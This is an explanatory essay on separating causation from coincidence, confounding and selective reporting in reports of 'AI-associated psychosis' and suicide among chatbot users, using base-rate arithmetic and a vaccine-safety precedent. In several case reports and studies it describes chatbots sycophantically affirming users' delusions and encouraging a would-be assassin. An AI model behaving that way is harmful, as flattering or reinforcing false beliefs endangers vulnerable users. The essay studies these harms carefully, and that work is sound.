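# Separating causation from selection when rare harms appear among hundreds of millions of chatbot users

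## The reported harms and the terms needed to study them

AI-associated psychosis refers to psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or worsen during heavy use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is not a formal diagnosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer this term to the popular label "AI psychosis" because the popular label implies that chatbots cause the symptoms, which nobody has yet established. Suicide is a related concern, because press reports describe people who killed themselves after a chatbot apparently encouraged them.

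Roughly a billion people use chatbots every week. In a population that large, many people would develop psychosis and many would die by suicide each year even if chatbots did no harm. Reports of people who fell ill while using a chatbot are therefore hard to interpret.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. A person in this state may hold delusions, hear or see things that are not there (hallucinations), or think and speak in a disordered way. Psychosis is a state rather than a single illness, and it can occur in schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, after taking some drugs, or after long sleeplessness. It can also accompany mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy with racing thoughts. Delusions are "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", a definition that *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* takes from the DSM-5,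 the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. This fixity helps distinguish delusions from the strange ideas that many healthy people entertain.

A first psychotic episode often follows a prodrome, a period of milder symptoms and changed behaviour such as poor sleep, withdrawal from friends and suspicions the person only half believes. In schizophrenia and related disorders, the prodrome tends to occur in adolescence and early adulthood, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that this age group also uses generative AI the most. Illness and chatbot use would therefore overlap in young people even if they were unrelated.

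### How the concern arose

In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an early warning in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* traces it to a gut feeling he had after trying ChatGPT. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), he reasoned that the conversation seems realistic while the technology behind it is obscure, which together leave room for paranoia in people prone to psychosis. In one of the editorial's imaginary examples, a user stays up all night with a chatbot, arrives at a plan to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), Østergaard conceded that all this had been speculation at the time.

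*Rolling Stone*, *The New York Times*, *Futurism* and *The Wall Street Journal* then reported cases in the spring and summer of 2025. Typically, the user began with everyday questions and gradually became convinced that they had uncovered hidden truths, or that the chatbot was conscious, divine or in love with them. Two cases ended in deaths. In one, a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness believed that he had met a sentient being called Juliet inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had removed her. In the other, a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness came to believe people around him were conspiring against him, and ChatGPT appears to have affirmed this belief. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues later compiled 20 press cases in *The Lancet Psychiatry*.

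Clinicians usually have a full medical history, which journalists seldom do. *You’re Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first clinical reports. It describes a 26-year-old woman under treatment for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, with no previous psychosis. After a long period on call with little sleep, she asked ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT first warned her that no program could replace him. It later listed traces of his life online, mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital. She recovered on antipsychotic medication but had a second episode three months later.

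A Danish case is harder to explain by earlier illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), which Østergaard co-wrote, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment, which he found uncannily apt. Over the next four weeks, he and ChatGPT developed the idea of a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He contacted several politicians, and his family took him to hospital. Seven months after discharge he was well and working full-time.

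Searches of psychiatric records have found more possible cases. Aarhus University's *New research* reports 38 patients, and *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports 28.

### Five explanations for the same event

When somebody becomes psychotic while using a chatbot heavily, the possible explanations are coincidence, confounding by earlier illness, reverse causation, selective reporting and causation.

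Coincidence means that the person would have fallen ill at the same time and to the same degree anyway, and happened to be one of the very many people who use a chatbot. The subject of a delusion is weak evidence about its origin, even when the subject is the chatbot itself, because delusions have long featured the technology of their day. Augustin and colleagues list radio, television, satellites and the internet among the precedents. Pierre and colleagues take the possibility of coincidence seriously even for their own patient, whose second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

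Confounding is the distortion that arises when a common cause produces both chatbot use and illness. The same patient had a mood disorder, took a prescription stimulant, had barely slept and described herself as given to magical thinking. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who had no part in her care, said in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that people with psychiatric diagnoses are lonelier and more isolated than others, and that isolation leads to longer and more frequent chatbot sessions. Epidemiologists call this selection into use. Unlike coincidence, it would make psychosis more common among heavy users than light users even if chatbots were harmless.

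In reverse causation, the illness or its prodrome causes the heavy chatbot use. People in the early stages of a first episode of psychosis often consult search engines about their delusional perceptions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and a chatbot can now take the search engine's place. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had already been diagnosed with first-episode psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. If a journalist had met him a few months later, it might have been much harder to tell that the illness came first.

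Selective reporting explains which cases people hear about, but not why anyone became ill. Au Yeung and colleagues observe that dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists and medical journals, while nobody has good figures on the heavy users who come to no harm. Selective reporting can also hide cases. Staff in the Danish emergency department heard the young man mention ChatGPT and did not pursue it. The connection came out about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article on chatbot delusions and contacted its author, who had looked for Danish cases and found none.

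Causation means that without the chatbot the person would have stayed well, become less ill, or become ill later. Researchers most often propose sycophancy as the mechanism, meaning a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Developers tune chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and raters favour answers that match what they already believe. A chatbot may therefore offer support for a user's faint suspicion. Augustin and colleagues recount a press report of a man who asked ChatGPT to scan a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The output listed supposed references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Chat logs like his are good evidence that reinforcement took place, but they don't establish the counterfactual, which is what the same man would have believed and done without it.

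Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. Daniel, an invented patient, is 21. At 17 he had a bout of severe anxiety with some weeks of mild suspiciousness. Like nearly everyone on his university course, he uses a chatbot for essays. In January he starts to sleep badly, avoids his friends and wonders whether his lecturers are alluding to him. At three in the morning he has nobody else to ask, so he asks the chatbot, and his use rises from half an hour a day to five hours. The chatbot treats the allusions as a real pattern and suggests more of them. By March he is certain that the university is running an experiment on him, and his parents take him to hospital. His sister sends the logs to a newspaper, which prints the story.

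Daniel's chatbot use is a coincidence, since nearly all his classmates used one too. His earlier trouble raised his risk of psychosis and probably also made him like solitary conversation more, which is confounding. His use increased after the first symptoms, which is reverse causation. The chatbot's replies may then have turned a suspicion into a certainty, or brought his breakdown forward from the autumn to March, and either would be causation. The newspaper printed his story because there were logs to quote, and ignored a classmate who fell ill in the same month without using a chatbot. We cannot tell from Daniel's history alone how much of his illness would have been absent without the chatbot. Comparing groups of people can help estimate this, but it requires a few measures.

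### The basic measures

Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a stated time. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period. Exposure is the kind and amount of chatbot use under study. The table shows incidence and prevalence for an invented city of one million people, with exposure defined as more than three hours of chatbot use a day.

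| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| New cases of psychosis in the year | 60 | 270 |
| Incidence per 100,000 people a year | 60 | 30 |
| People with a psychotic illness at the year's end | 1,200 | 5,400 |
| Prevalence at the year's end | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 60 / 30 = 2. The attributable risk is the part of the exposed group's risk that would not exist without the exposure. The obvious estimate is the difference, 60 − 30 = 30 per 100,000 a year, which would mean that chatbots caused half of the heavy users' new cases.

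That estimate rests on a strong assumption about the background rate, which is the incidence heavy users would have had if chatbots had no effect on them. It assumes that this rate is 30 per 100,000. If heavy users include more people with earlier illness, and their background rate is really 50, the attributable risk falls to 10 per 100,000 and the relative risk that chatbots produce is 60 / 50 = 1.2. The table doesn't show which background rate is right. Reverse causation would lower the true figure again, because some of the 60 would be people like Daniel whose prodrome had made them heavy users.

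Prevalence is a poor guide to causes here. The 1,200 ill heavy users include people whose illness began long before chatbots existed.

Even the smaller attributable risk, 10 per 100,000, would mean 10,000 additional cases a year among a hundred million heavy users. A psychiatrist in the invented city could not easily notice the additional cases, because 50 of every 60 heavy users who became ill would have become ill anyway, and those 50 might look no different from the other ten.

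### Who holds which position

Østergaard told Aarhus University that he is "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but called his personal opinion uninteresting because the hypothesis needs empirical testing. He proposed case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments. The Danish case report goes somewhat further by endorsing the patient's own view that he would never have become ill without ChatGPT, though it acknowledges that the counterfactual is unknown. The timing gives that view some support, as the man uploaded his diary about three months before admission and his family noticed a marked change only eight weeks before. Yet he was also under heavy strain, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in the family, and giving a chatbot 200 pages of his diary could itself have been an early sign of illness. The case makes it more credible that a chatbot can cause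 such an illness in someone with no history of one, but does not establish it.

Morrin and his co-authors are more reserved. They find it plausible that chatbots amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable, and Augustin and colleagues propose a hypothesis, to be tested, about how this might work. Au Yeung and colleagues consider it an open question whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in somebody with no history of mental illness. In their editorial *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) call the phenomenon "no longer just a hypothesis", but they also acknowledge that there were no epidemiological studies of it.

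The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers about people close to them for Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* and obtained 60 usable descriptions of apparent cases. In 19, the person had a psychotic illness before using AI, and in another 19 the person had major risk factors such as drug use. Sixteen people had become eccentric but not clearly psychotic. Only six had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic. That count may be too high, because friends do not always know about earlier illness.

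Sceptics hold that base rates explain most of the reports. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, argues that a product with a billion weekly users will have millions who were already prone to delusions, though a commenter on *LLM-induced craziness and base rates* objects that his figure for the number affected is an assumption. Transformer's *AI psychosis stories roundup* includes another sceptic's remark that American emergency visits for mental health have stayed flat. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the invented city ten additional cases would raise the yearly total only from 320 to 330, and ordinary variation could easily hide that change.

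Masley argues that the trouble starts with people's interest in mysticism or conspiracy theories, often during a mental health episode. His counterfactual is that without ChatGPT, they would probably have found similar material through Google. Augustin and colleagues doubt that the two are equivalent because a chatbot, unlike a web page that shows every visitor the same text, keeps producing new material around one user's beliefs for as long as that user keeps typing.

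## Stating exactly what chatbots are said to cause

Masley disagrees with Augustin and colleagues about whether a chatbot does more harm than a search engine. The Danish case report raises the separate question of whether a chatbot can make a previously healthy man ill. "Chatbots cause psychosis" covers both claims and several more, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another. The title question of UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* is even vaguer, since a single genuine case would justify answering yes without showing how many cases to expect. A testable claim has to specify an outcome, a kind of chatbot use, an alternative to that use, and a population.

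### Four possible outcomes

A chatbot could cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It could hasten an illness that was coming anyway, as it may have done for Daniel if it brought his breakdown forward from the autumn to March. It could worsen an existing illness, causing a relapse or a longer episode. Or it could change only what the delusions are about, without affecting the illness's timing or severity. The usual definition of AI-associated psychosis covers symptoms that begin or worsen, so it does not distinguish between the first three possibilities.

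The table shows how these outcomes would affect incidence in a hypothetical group of 100,000 people who all start using a chatbot heavily on the same day. Their background rate is 50 new cases a year.

| What heavy use does | New cases, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Makes 25 more people ill each year | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Brings every onset forward by six months | 75 | 50 | 50 |
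| Worsens existing illness | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Changes only the theme of delusions | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Hastening produces a surplus only once. In the first year, the group has its usual 50 cases plus the 25 that were due in the following six months. In the second year, it loses those 25 but gains 25 from the third. A twelve-month study would find a relative risk of 1.5 whether chatbots hastened illness or caused cases that would never otherwise have occurred. After three years, the total would be 175 if chatbots hastened illness, 225 if they caused new cases, and 150 if they had no effect. Hastening is still a harm, because a person who falls ill at 19 instead of 22 loses three healthy years. It also complicates any estimate of the probability that a chatbot caused one person's illness.

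In Ontario, according to the University of Ottawa, people born in 1990–1994 had 74.1% more diagnoses of psychotic disorder by age 20 than people born in 1975–1979, but only 37.5% more by age 30. The percentage gap narrowed, as it would under hastening, but the number of additional cases could still have grown. For example, if 200 in every 100,000 of the older group had a diagnosis by 20 and 600 by 30, the younger group would have 348 and 825. The surplus would then have grown from 148 to 225, whereas pure hastening would make it shrink towards zero. Chatbots cannot explain the gap at 20, because the younger group passed that age before ChatGPT existed.

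To detect worsening, researchers would have to follow people who already have a diagnosis and compare their relapses, days in hospital or severity of symptoms. A count of first episodes would miss the effect, however large.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues find that the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, often grandiose, while hallucinations are rare and disordered thinking is not prominent. Counting only diagnoses of schizophrenia might therefore miss many of these cases, and counting any strange belief about AI would include people who are eccentric but well.

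Claims about suicide also need to specify the effect and the outcome. A chatbot might lead someone who already has suicidal thoughts to make an attempt, or supply information that makes an attempt more lethal. Conversations about suicidal plans, suicide attempts and deaths are separate outcomes, and a study of one cannot replace a study of the others.

### How delusions change while incidence stays the same

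People had delusions about new technology long before chatbots. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, cite John Haslam's 1810 description of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. People who feel that their thoughts are not their own look for an explanation and find one in the technology of the day. They don't need to have used it themselves, since some patients who had delusions about the internet had never used a computer.

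Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008), in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, examined 120 randomly chosen records of first admissions for schizophrenia. Delusions of outside control and delusions with technical themes became more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. A similar change is under way with newer technology. Burns, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *‘The algorithm is hacked’*, reviewed the records of 228 patients who attended a programme for psychotic disorders in Los Angeles between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 had delusions involving new technology, such as hacked phones or coded messages in Spotify playlists. The odds of such a theme rose by about 15% a year, although staff may also have become more likely to ask about it.

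Everyone in these two studies was already a patient, so neither could show whether incidence, the rate of new cases, was rising. Kirkbride, Errazuriz and colleagues (2012), in *Incidence of Schizophrenia and Other Psychoses in England, 1950–2009*, reviewed 83 publications and found no evidence of an overall change in incidence over a period when television and then the internet reached most homes. If 30 in every 100,000 people fall ill each year both before and after television arrives, and ten of the 30 now have delusions about television, television has probably changed the theme of ten people's delusions without adding to the number who fall ill.

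The English result makes a large effect of television or the internet unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one, because the rates Kirkbride and colleagues pooled varied widely between studies and other causes of psychosis may have become rarer at the same time. Some studies from other high-income countries report a rise in incidence and others a decline, according to *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors*. In Ontario, incidence rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023 but was stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026).

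Researchers disagree about how far the precedent applies to chatbots. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard the reported cases as familiar illness with new content, but concede that chatbots converse, unlike books and films, and that their replies may change the risk. Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that people are moving from delusions about technology to delusions that they build by interacting with it. Israeli psychiatrists described a partial precedent for this in 2011, when they reported internet-related psychosis in three previously well people. Bokhari and colleagues warn that anyone who expects delusions to follow technology can count every new theme as confirmation. Delusions about chatbots would become more common whether or not chatbots made anyone ill, so their spread does not show whether chatbots cause illness.

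### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object

In 2026, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a typology in *The Lancet Digital Health* that sorts cases by the chatbot's role. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains it in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

A chatbot acts as a catalyst when it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, and as an amplifier when it worsens the symptoms of someone who has such a history. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a pretend romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. A chatbot acts as a co-author when it helps develop a story that leads towards dangerous action. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his idea that he was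 an assassin. A chatbot is an object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself. Someone who is developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and would probably go on to develop schizophrenia even if the chatbot disappeared.

A chatbot can have more than one of these roles in the same case. In Torous's description, only the catalyst role adds to incidence. An amplifier adds relapses and can raise prevalence by making episodes last longer. "Co-author" and "object" describe the conversation and the delusion, not whether the person would have fallen ill anyway.

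However, Torous describes the catalyst in two ways that do not cover the same people. One requires only that the person has no previous psychotic illness, which a clinician can check, while the other requires that the person was not likely to develop the illness without the chatbot, which is a counterfactual. Daniel had never been psychotic, but he was probably in a prodrome when his chatbot use increased, so he fits the first description and perhaps not the second. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes an amplifier as something that reinforces prodromal symptoms, which would make Daniel an amplifier case. Yet some people with symptoms like his never become psychotic. If Daniel would have been one of them, the chatbot added a case to the year's incidence, whichever label he receives. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center have sorted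 patients into the four roles, but this cannot establish whether a patient would have become psychotic without the chatbot.

Torous believes that chatbots are very rarely catalysts, partly because he expected a wave of patients that never came. His experience is evidence against a very large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one, which would be as hard to notice in his clinic as in the invented city.

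### The kind of use

Using a chatbot at all is the easiest exposure to define, but a poor one to study. About a third of people aged 4 to 17 already report using generative AI every day, and as use spreads, those who never use it are likely to differ from everyone else in many other ways.

Heavy use is more informative, but measuring it in hours doesn't distinguish programming from confiding in a chatbot. Among Chinese college students, depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. Suppose 100,000 heavy users have a background rate of 50 cases per 100,000, and only emotional use is harmful, doubling the risk for the 20,000 who use chatbots that way. Those 20,000 would have 20 cases instead of 10, the other 80,000 would have their usual 40, and the relative risk for heavy users as a whole would be 60 / 50 = 1.2. The study would appear to show a 20% increase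 in risk for all heavy users, when the risk had doubled for a fifth of them and stayed the same for the rest. Studying emotional use alone would avoid this problem, but confounding would be harder to rule out because distress is itself a reason to confide in a chatbot.

Torous lists features that often accompany harm, including conversations of thousands of messages, the use of voice instead of text, and a belief that the chatbot is sentient. Belief in sentience is a bad measure of exposure because it may already be a delusion. A study that used it would partly compare deluded people with everyone else, and would find more psychosis among the "exposed" even if chatbots were harmless.

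Two people who spend the same number of hours with a chatbot could still have different exposures if they use different models. In JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a team including Jutla tested three versions of ChatGPT on prompts with psychotic content. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers, but GPT-5 did better than the free product. People at risk of psychosis may also be more likely to be poor, and so to use the free version, which would make that version look more dangerous than it is.

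Anyone who claims that models are "sycophantic" also has to specify the test. Au Yeung and colleagues describe one in which models dropped a correct answer to suit the user about 15% of the time, and another, with medical images, in which the best commercial model had a sycophancy rate of about 46%. Neither measured whether models reinforce delusions. A third test did, using simulated conversations, and every model reinforced them to some degree.

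### The alternative

A chatbot can only be harmful compared with something else. Suppose that, of 100,000 people with early suspicions like Daniel's, 100 would become psychotic with neither a chatbot nor a search engine, 120 with a search engine, 120 with an agreeable chatbot, and 90 with a chatbot that gently questioned them. It would then be correct to say that the agreeable chatbot causes 20 additional cases compared with using neither, none compared with the search engine, and 30 compared with the questioning chatbot.

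A parent deciding whether to take a chatbot away needs to know what their child would do without it. Many people in a first episode might well use a search engine instead. A developer can choose how agreeable to make a chatbot, so the comparison between two chatbots is more useful to them.

The alternative also determines how to treat lost sleep. If someone was sleeping badly before they started using the chatbot, poor sleep is a possible confounder. If the chatbot kept them awake, lost sleep is one way it did harm, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. But that part of the effect would disappear if the alternative were a video game that kept the same person up just as late.

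### The population

The size of the claimed effect can depend greatly on whether the claim covers everyone or only people at raised risk. If heavy use increased risk by half, it would add 15 cases a year per 100,000 people in a group with a background rate of 30 per 100,000, and 500 in a group with a background rate of 1,000 per 100,000. The relative risk may also differ between the groups. Chatbots might have no effect on most people and still cause relapses in people with schizophrenia, in which case Masley and the clinicians who worry about vulnerable patients could both be largely right.

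Heavy users also differ from the general public. In a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. Researchers studying people at elevated risk should identify them by factors that predate the heavy use, such as a previous episode or a family history, because the chatbot could have caused suspicions that appear later.

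### Rewriting a headline

In October 2026, Dupré (2026) reported on a paper in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, whose full headline adds that the chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". The article's summary is more cautious, stating that extensive use "can be linked to" severe outcomes, including suicide. A link would exist even if chatbots caused no harm and distressed people simply used them more. The headline also doesn't specify which harms it means, how much use causes them, or what the users would have done otherwise.

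A testable version of the claim might be: "Among people aged 18 to 30 who have never had a psychotic episode, six months of emotional conversation with chatbot A for at least an hour a day causes more first episodes over three years than the same use of chatbot B, which endorses false beliefs half as often in a published test." Psychiatrists who did not know which chatbot each person had used would make the diagnoses, and they would give a delusion about a chatbot no more weight than a delusion about the neighbours. Dates of onset would help to distinguish episodes that chatbot A brought forward from episodes that would not otherwise have happened. If large and otherwise similar groups had the same number of first episodes, that would be strong evidence against the claim, though both chatbots might still cause more episodes than a search engine. Relapse and suicide would need separate claims.

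## Calculating how many cases would occur among users anyway

Anyone who claims that chatbots add cases of psychosis or suicide has to know roughly how many cases would occur without them. The calculation takes one line:

expected cases = users × background rate × time

For the number of users, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion a week across the company's products. For the background rate of psychosis, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled 44 estimates and arrived at 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 adults a year. Over one year:

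1,200,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 319,200

If chatbots had no effect on anyone, about 319,000 users would still have a first psychotic episode each year. That is about 6,100 a week, or 870 a day.

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year available, or about 9 per 100,000 people worldwide. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* gives 8.8 after adjusting for age structure. At 9 per 100,000, about 108,000 users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 300 a day.

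Both rates were measured before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A rate from 2026 would include any cases that chatbots had caused, so comparing users with it would understate the harm. But other causes of psychosis and suicide may have become more or less common since the two rates were measured.

The figure of 319,000 covers only first episodes, but AI-associated psychosis also includes existing illness that gets worse. If 0.4% of users, or 4.8 million people, already have a psychotic illness and a quarter of them relapse in a given year, there would be another 1.2 million episodes even if chatbots had no effect.

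### Adjusting for age, country and recent use

A multinational study cited by Jongsma and colleagues found a rate of 44.2 first episodes per 100,000 a year at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. Many of ChatGPT's users are young. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that adults aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6% of consumer requests in September 2026, and those aged 65 and over sent 2.7%.

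Suppose that everyone over 24 has a rate of 20 per 100,000. The overall rate is 23.6 if people aged 18 to 24 make up 15% of adults, and rises by 16% to 27.4 if they make up 30.6%. The true adjustment may be smaller, because OpenAI's data give shares of requests, not users, and young people may send more requests each. For suicide, the adjustment may lower the expected rate, since suicide rates rise with age in many countries.

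The expected number of cases depends more on country than on age. The estimates that Jongsma and colleagues pooled range from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study. Applied to 1.2 billion users, those rates give 76,000 and 1,080,000 first episodes a year. Of the 177 studies in the review, 140 came from Europe and two from Africa, but ChatGPT's users are much more widely spread. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that relative growth is fastest in Africa and Asia and that more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English.

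Some of the variation between countries reflects how researchers counted. The pooled rate of non-affective psychosis (psychosis that is not part of a mood disorder) was 17.4 per 100,000 in studies of people contacting a service for the first time, but 90.9 in population registers, which cover a whole health system. A researcher who used a register to count cases among chatbot users, but took the background rate from first-contact studies, would find about five times as many cases as expected even if chatbots were harmless.

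Real differences in incidence remain between places even when the method is the same. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in Chile between 2005 and 2018* cites a comparison that used one standard method in 17 places across six countries and found sevenfold variation. *Reprioritising global mental health* describes roughly threefold differences between sites in Nigeria, India and Trinidad.

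The proper calculation would multiply the number of users in each country and age group by the rate for that group, then add up the results. OpenAI could count the users in each group, but the data it publishes in *Signals individual data* (2026) do not include those counts. They rank countries by messages per person and show each age group's share of messages. For much of Africa and Asia, no reliable rates exist.

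Suicide rates by continent range from 6.6 per 100,000 in South America to 11.1 in Europe, according to Our World in Data. At those rates, between 79,000 and 133,000 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year. This range is less precise than it looks because WHO's figures for 97 countries, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides, rely on modelling. Officials also often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent.

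Reports of harm usually mention that the person had recently used a chatbot. OpenAI counts people as active if they have sent a message in the past seven days, so nearly all of the 6,100 users who fall ill in an average week will have used a chatbot within the previous two weeks, and a journalist could truthfully report this about each of them.

Counting only people who had a long conversation on the day their episode began reduces the number. If 2% of weekly users have a conversation lasting an hour or more on any given day, about 6,400 people a year would have a first psychotic episode on the same day as such a conversation by coincidence. This assumes that people who are about to fall ill talk to chatbots no more than anyone else. If sleeplessness made them three times as likely to have long conversations, the number would be about 19,000 without chatbots causing any of the episodes.

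### The vaccine precedent

Vaccine researchers faced the same problem in 2009, when governments were about to vaccinate huge numbers of people against H1N1 swine flu. The researchers were especially worried about Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system damages the nerves and causes weakness or even paralysis, because cases had increased after an American vaccination campaign in 1976–77. *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, Eskola and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2009) calculated in advance how many illnesses would follow vaccination by coincidence.

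At the British rate of 1.87 cases per 100,000 people a year, 10 million vaccinated people would have 21.5 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome within six weeks:

10,000,000 × 1.87 / 100,000 × 42 / 365 = 21.5

The same 10 million people would have about 3.6 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome within a week and 0.5 within a day, as well as 5.75 sudden deaths within six weeks. Black and colleagues expected 200 or more coincidental cases of the syndrome if the United States vaccinated 100 million people. Among a million vaccinated pregnant women, 397 would miscarry within a day of vaccination by coincidence.

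In 2006, Israel interrupted its influenza vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of vaccination, without first calculating how many such deaths would occur by chance. All four were at high risk of sudden death because of their age and existing illnesses. More than one in 1,000 people in that population died every week, so about 20 deaths would have been expected within 24 hours of vaccination by chance.

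Black and colleagues also warned against using a rate from the wrong population. Among men aged 65 and over, the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome and related conditions was 10.13 per 100,000 a year in Finland and 4.57 in Britain. Differences in diagnosis could explain part of that gap. When researchers in an earlier American study checked the charts behind Guillain-Barré diagnoses in hospital databases, they confirmed only 14% as definite cases and rejected 31%.

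The vaccine did carry a small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. In *Guillain-Barré syndrome and influenza A (H1N1) 2009 monovalent inactivated vaccines* (2013), Daniel Salmon and colleagues combined data on about 23 million vaccinated Americans. They compared the period of possible risk after vaccination with another period in the same people's lives. Healio (2013) reports that they identified 77 cases and that the rate was 2.35 times as high in the risk period (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 4.01). This amounts to 1.6 additional cases per million vaccinations, or 160 per 100 million.

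Other studies gave broadly compatible results. *International collaboration to assess the risk of Guillain-Barré* found a relative incidence of 2.42. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* (Romio, Weibel and colleagues, 2014) found 1.4 in Europe, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.8, which is compatible with no effect but also with as many as three additional cases per million.

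An accurate count of expected coincidental cases does not rule out harm. The figure of 200 for the United States in 2009 was correct, but the vaccine was not harmless. In *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011) calculated how many background cases to expect during Ontario's campaign and how many additional cases to expect if the vaccine did cause the syndrome. Anyone estimating harm from chatbots should calculate both numbers, because the second shows whether the available data could reveal the harm.

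### The sceptics' argument, premise by premise

The base-rate argument that Masley and other sceptics make has five premises and a conclusion:

1. More than a billion people use chatbots every week. OpenAI's own count is enough to establish this.
2. If chatbots had no effect, their users would develop psychosis about as often as other people. This is plausible, and the youth of ChatGPT's users suggests a somewhat higher rate, though the mix of countries could push it either way.
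3. Hundreds of thousands of users would therefore have a first episode each year anyway. Even at the very low rate in Santiago, the number would be about 76,000.
4. Many of these people would discuss their delusions with a chatbot or have delusions about one. This is also likely, given how readily delusions take up new technology.
5. Journalists and doctors have described far fewer cases than that. This is true, but they hear about only a small and unrepresentative share of cases, so the shortfall does not show that the total is normal.
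6. The reports therefore give no reason to believe that chatbots cause psychosis.

The conclusion is sound for reports that establish only that someone used a chatbot heavily and then became psychotic, because we should expect thousands of such cases whether or not chatbots are dangerous. It is less convincing when chat logs show the chatbot encouraging the user, though even these logs don't establish whether the person would have become psychotic anyway.

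Base rates don't show that chatbots cause little or no psychosis, though some sceptics want to conclude this. Masley's calculation, quoted in *LLM-induced craziness and base rates*, shows why. He estimates that one person in 444 is especially prone to religious delusions, or about 2.25 million of a billion weekly users. He then assumes that 10,000 users believe a chatbot is God, and finds this number unsurprising compared with the 2.25 million.

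But the 2.25 million are a pool of vulnerable people, and we can't infer from their number how many would have developed a new delusion without a chatbot. Both of Masley's figures would be unchanged even if chatbots had caused all 10,000 of the beliefs.

In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander estimated the yearly incidence of AI psychosis at between one in 100,000 on a strict definition and one in 10,000 on a loose one. The strict rate would mean 12,000 cases a year among 1.2 billion users. Even if all of these cases were caused by chatbots, chatbots would have added less than 4% to the 319,000 first episodes of psychosis expected anyway.

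### How much harm the background rate can hide

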